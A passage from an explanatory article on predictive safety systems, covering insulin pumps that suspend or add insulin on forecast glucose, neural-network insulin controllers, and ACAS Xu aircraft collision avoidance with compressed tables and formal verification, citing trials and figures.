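Predictions also control machines other than cars. Some insulin pumps stop delivering insulin when they forecast low blood glucose, and collision avoidance systems choose which way an aircraft should turn or climb. Like emergency braking, both have to act before the danger is certain, but they have more time and different ways to fail safely.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A pump gives them a small continuous supply, called basal insulin, and larger doses with meals. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Too little for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

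### From glucose readings to a stopped pump

A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes. The simplest forecast fits a straight line to the last few readings and extends it. Suppose the last four readings are 126, 120, 116 and 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The best-fitting line falls by 1.04 mg/dL a minute and reaches 79 mg/dL half an hour after the last reading.

*The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian medical societies, gives the rule for the commercial system Basal-IQ. The pump stops insulin if it predicts that glucose will fall to 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes, or if the latest reading is 70 or less. In the example, it would stop now, while glucose is still a normal 110. It resumes insulin when glucose rises or the forecast improves, after ten minutes without sensor data, or once it has withheld insulin for two hours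 in any two-and-a-half-hour period.

Another pump, the MiniMed 640G, lets the user choose the low limit. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of the condition in children and adolescents, the pump stops when glucose is within 70 mg/dL of that limit and is forecast to be within 20 mg/dL of it in 30 minutes. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, this pump would also stop in the example.

A pump has to act early because it cannot take back insulin it has already delivered. According to the position statement, stopping the pump works too slowly to treat low blood sugar that has already begun.

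The long forecast also magnifies sensor errors. If the last reading had been 113 instead of 110, the line would have reached 86.5 and the pump would have kept running. With four readings, an error in the newest one changes the 30-minute forecast by two and a half times the error.

A line like this is a simple formula that the pump refits to the wearer's own readings every few minutes, without any training on other people's data.

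### Alarms and automatic suspension

Some systems only warn the wearer. *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance* (Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues, 2019) describes a Dexcom sensor that alerts the wearer to predicted low blood sugar, leaving time to eat something. Sugar works faster than stopping the pump, but a sleeping wearer has to wake up and eat it. Older suspension systems respond to a measured low instead of a forecast. They sound an alarm, then stop basal insulin for up to two hours if the wearer does nothing. These systems reduce time spent in hypoglycaemia, particularly at night.

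In *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children*, Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) tested predictive suspension at home for six weeks in 103 people aged 6 to 72. Each person used a pump with the feature for part of the trial and without it for the rest, in random order. Their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 2.6% of the time with the feature (about 37 minutes a day) and 3.2% without it (about 46 minutes). Average glucose did not rise. Reports of the trial give a 31% reduction in time below 70 mg/dL, but these two figures imply 19%, so the 31% must come from a different comparison.

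The systematic review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of threshold and predictive insulin suspension, with 1,130 participants in total. Ten of the studies were randomised. Manufacturers funded five trials and supported three more in kind.

*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* describes 52 suspensions in ten adults who did not eat anything to raise their glucose. The suspensions lasted 41 minutes on average, and none was associated with hypoglycaemia. As with automatic braking, individual records cannot show which suspensions were needed. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing total time below the glucose limit with and without the feature.

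The wearer and the pump can also both treat the same episode of low glucose. If the wearer eats sugar while the pump is withholding insulin, glucose may rise too far. The position statement advises pregnant women who have eaten sugar to restart basal insulin as soon as their glucose is back to normal.

### Pumps that also add insulin

Control-IQ, a system sold by Tandem Diabetes Care, can increase or reduce insulin, and gives extra doses when glucose is high. This makes a falsely high reading more dangerous. If the sensor reports 250 mg/dL when the true value is 120, a pump that can only suspend insulin keeps delivering its normal basal rate, but a pump that can add insulin may push glucose too low.

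The main US trial of Control-IQ, published in 2019, followed 168 people aged 14 to 71 for six months. Researchers randomly assigned 112 to the automated system and 56 to a sensor and a pump they controlled themselves. With automation, time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was 0.88 points lower with automation, or about 13 minutes a day. The comparison pumps could not suspend insulin for predicted lows, so the trial does not show how much of that reduction suspension alone would have achieved.

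Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, which is blood sugar so low that the person needs someone else's help. The automated group was followed for about 56 person-years, so by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 5 per 100 person-years. One patient developed ketoacidosis after a failure in the tubing that delivers insulin under the skin. Better predictions would not have helped, because the insulin was not reaching the body.

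During the trial, the researchers also found a software error that could stop insulin delivery for several hours or cause an unwanted dose when delivery restarted. They suspended automated control for 33 patients, typically for two weeks, until an update was ready. The patients kept using their pumps manually, and no serious harm resulted.

Later trials found similar gains. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials and found 11.75 percentage points more time in range, but no significant reduction in daytime lows. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* describes a 13-week trial of 102 children aged two to six, in which time in range rose from 57% to 69% with automation and from 55% to 56% without it. Two of the three severe lows happened in the automated group, which was twice as large,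 so the rates were equal.

*Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* reports fewer episodes of severe low blood sugar and less ketoacidosis over 12 months than in historical records. This evidence is weaker because the study had no control group, and improvements in sensors and treatment could also explain some of the difference.

### Neural networks in insulin pumps

Most of this evidence does not come from learned models. Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia, whose work led to Control-IQ, later tested a neural network that controls insulin. In the university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), Kovatchev calls this test the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas, which implies that Control-IQ was not data-driven.

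The network imitates an existing controller, which is based on differential equations for the body's use of glucose and insulin, according to BiotechHunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The group trained the network on about 4.5 million simulated days of the original controller's operation, according to a review of seven randomised trials by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. The original controller is easier to imitate than a human driver because it is a fixed program that always gives the same dose for the same inputs.

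Fifteen adults used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel. Their glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. When both controllers ran on the same inputs, their doses differed by an average of only 0.031 units an hour. The network needed about a sixth of the computing time, which matters in a small pump. The trial was too short and small to detect rare failures, and the university said the system needed more research before patients could use it.

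A newer network, AIDANET, takes up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500. Six adults used it for a week without telling it about meals, and their glucose was in range 68% of the time. In another trial, a learned model predicted low glucose and stopped the pump, but both groups had the model, so we cannot tell from the trial whether it predicts better than straight-line extrapolation.

Two of the systems in the review recommended mealtime doses that the wearer could accept or change. Neither significantly improved time in range, although one also had predictive alarms and could suspend insulin. In the trial of the other, participants accepted 79% of the adaptive system's recommendations, compared with 94% of those from an ordinary dose calculator. The lower acceptance rate may explain part of the result, but neither trial compared advice with automatic delivery. Advice can still work well. A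 voice assistant that used clinician-approved dosing rules helped people with type 2 diabetes reach their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

These trials are stronger evidence for automatic insulin delivery than for learned prediction. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* suggests that machine learning may for now be most useful for running proven controllers with less computation.

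### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes two members of a newer family, ACAS X. ACAS Xa is a direct replacement for TCAS II, and ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also recommend turns. A wrong recommendation could steer an aircraft towards the one it is meant to avoid.

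Either a pilot or an autopilot can carry out the recommendation. Suppose it comes 25 seconds before the two aircraft would meet, and the aircraft climbs at 8 metres a second. An autopilot that responds immediately gains 200 metres of height, and a pilot who takes five seconds to respond gains 160. Leaving the action to a person therefore reduces safety much less here than it does two seconds before a car crash, and the pilot may know about terrain or other traffic that is missing from the system's data. Automatic execution has a greater advantage if a remote pilot depends on a slow or unreliable radio link.

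For turns, ACAS Xu chooses among five options: "clear of conflict", which means no action, and a weak or strong turn to either side. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The system describes each encounter with seven numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous recommendation. It rounds these to the nearest entry in a table, which lists the expected penalty for each option, and picks the option with the lowest.

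Engineers calculate the costs in advance with a Markov decision process, a model of how each action changes the chances of what happens next. The calculation resembles the cost rule for braking but also accounts for later decisions. The results fill five tables, one for each previous recommendation, and each table covers nearly 90 million situations. Together they hold about 2.2 billion costs, too many for much of the equipment on board to store.

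#### Replacing the tables with networks

Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the tables used by a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network has six layers of 50 units, and the 45 together contain about 600,000 adjustable numbers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the tables in simulation.

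Boniol and colleagues later compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, one situation at a time. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of situations that needed no action, but only 57% to 70% of those that needed a turn. An overall average would hide this difference. If 95% of situations needed no action, a network that matched the tables in 97% of those and 60% of the rest would still match them in about 95% of all situations.

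The two results can both be true. A strong left turn instead of a weak one counts as a mismatch but may still prevent a collision, and a later recommendation can correct an early mistake. Boniol and colleagues also propose a competing method, and they did not measure how many mismatches would lead to a collision. However, the networks were least faithful in the situations where an error mattered most.

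#### What the proofs covered

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove some statements about such networks. An engineer might want to prove that a network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The program searches that range of inputs for a combination that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the engineer has an example of the fault. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the range, including values between the table's entries.

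The search is difficult because each unit outputs either zero or its input, depending on whether the input is negative. A network with 300 units therefore has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex splits the problem into cases only when necessary. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that this and other improvements made it possible to check networks about ten times larger than before.

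These proofs covered selected safety properties of a prototype's networks, but not the sensors, the values in the original table or whole encounters between aircraft. A network can satisfy every rule the engineers wrote and still give different outputs from the table in many situations that no rule covers.

Boniol and colleagues describe the certified tables as the logic used in operation, and the networks did not replace them. One proposed compromise, called a safety net, uses a network but keeps parts of the table for situations where the network is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues instead compress the tables into decision diagrams, which merge repeated patterns and give exactly the same recommendation as the original tables for every entry.

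That option requires a table to compress. ACAS Xu receives seven numbers, and engineers have already calculated the right answer for each entry in its table. A car's camera produces millions of numbers per image, and no table lists which images contain a pedestrian.

### Time, costs and control

| | Emergency braking | Pump that suspends insulin | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | About one to two seconds | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
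| Cost of acting needlessly | A possible crash from behind | Higher glucose for a while | A disrupted flight path, possibly towards other traffic |
| Cost of failing to act | A crash | Hypoglycaemia | A mid-air collision |
| Safe default | Slow down, if traffic behind allows | Return to the preset basal rate | None that stops the aircraft; it has to keep flying |
| Who can override | The driver, if there is one | The wearer, if awake | The pilot, on board or remote |

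False alarms are easier to control when decisions are further apart. A pump that makes one decision with each reading makes 288 a day. If one in 100,000 wrongly suspended insulin, the wearer would have a false suspension about every 347 days. The same error rate would cause false braking about every 2.8 hours in a car that makes ten decisions a second. A needless suspension also does little harm, so the pump can act on a fairly low probability of hypoglycaemia.

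Stopping is not always the safe default. A pump that loses its sensor goes back to delivering insulin, because stopping for too long is also dangerous. For an aircraft, even holding its course may be wrong. A car's designers have a simpler fallback, because slowing down usually reduces the danger. But the Cruise crash showed that choosing between stopping and moving can still be difficult.

Pumps are also easier to study than cars or aircraft. Glucose leaves the target range on most days, so a trial with about 100 people can measure a benefit within weeks. Serious car crashes and mid-air collisions are too rare for trials of that size, so researchers rely on crash records, simulation and, where the inputs are simple enough, mathematical proof.
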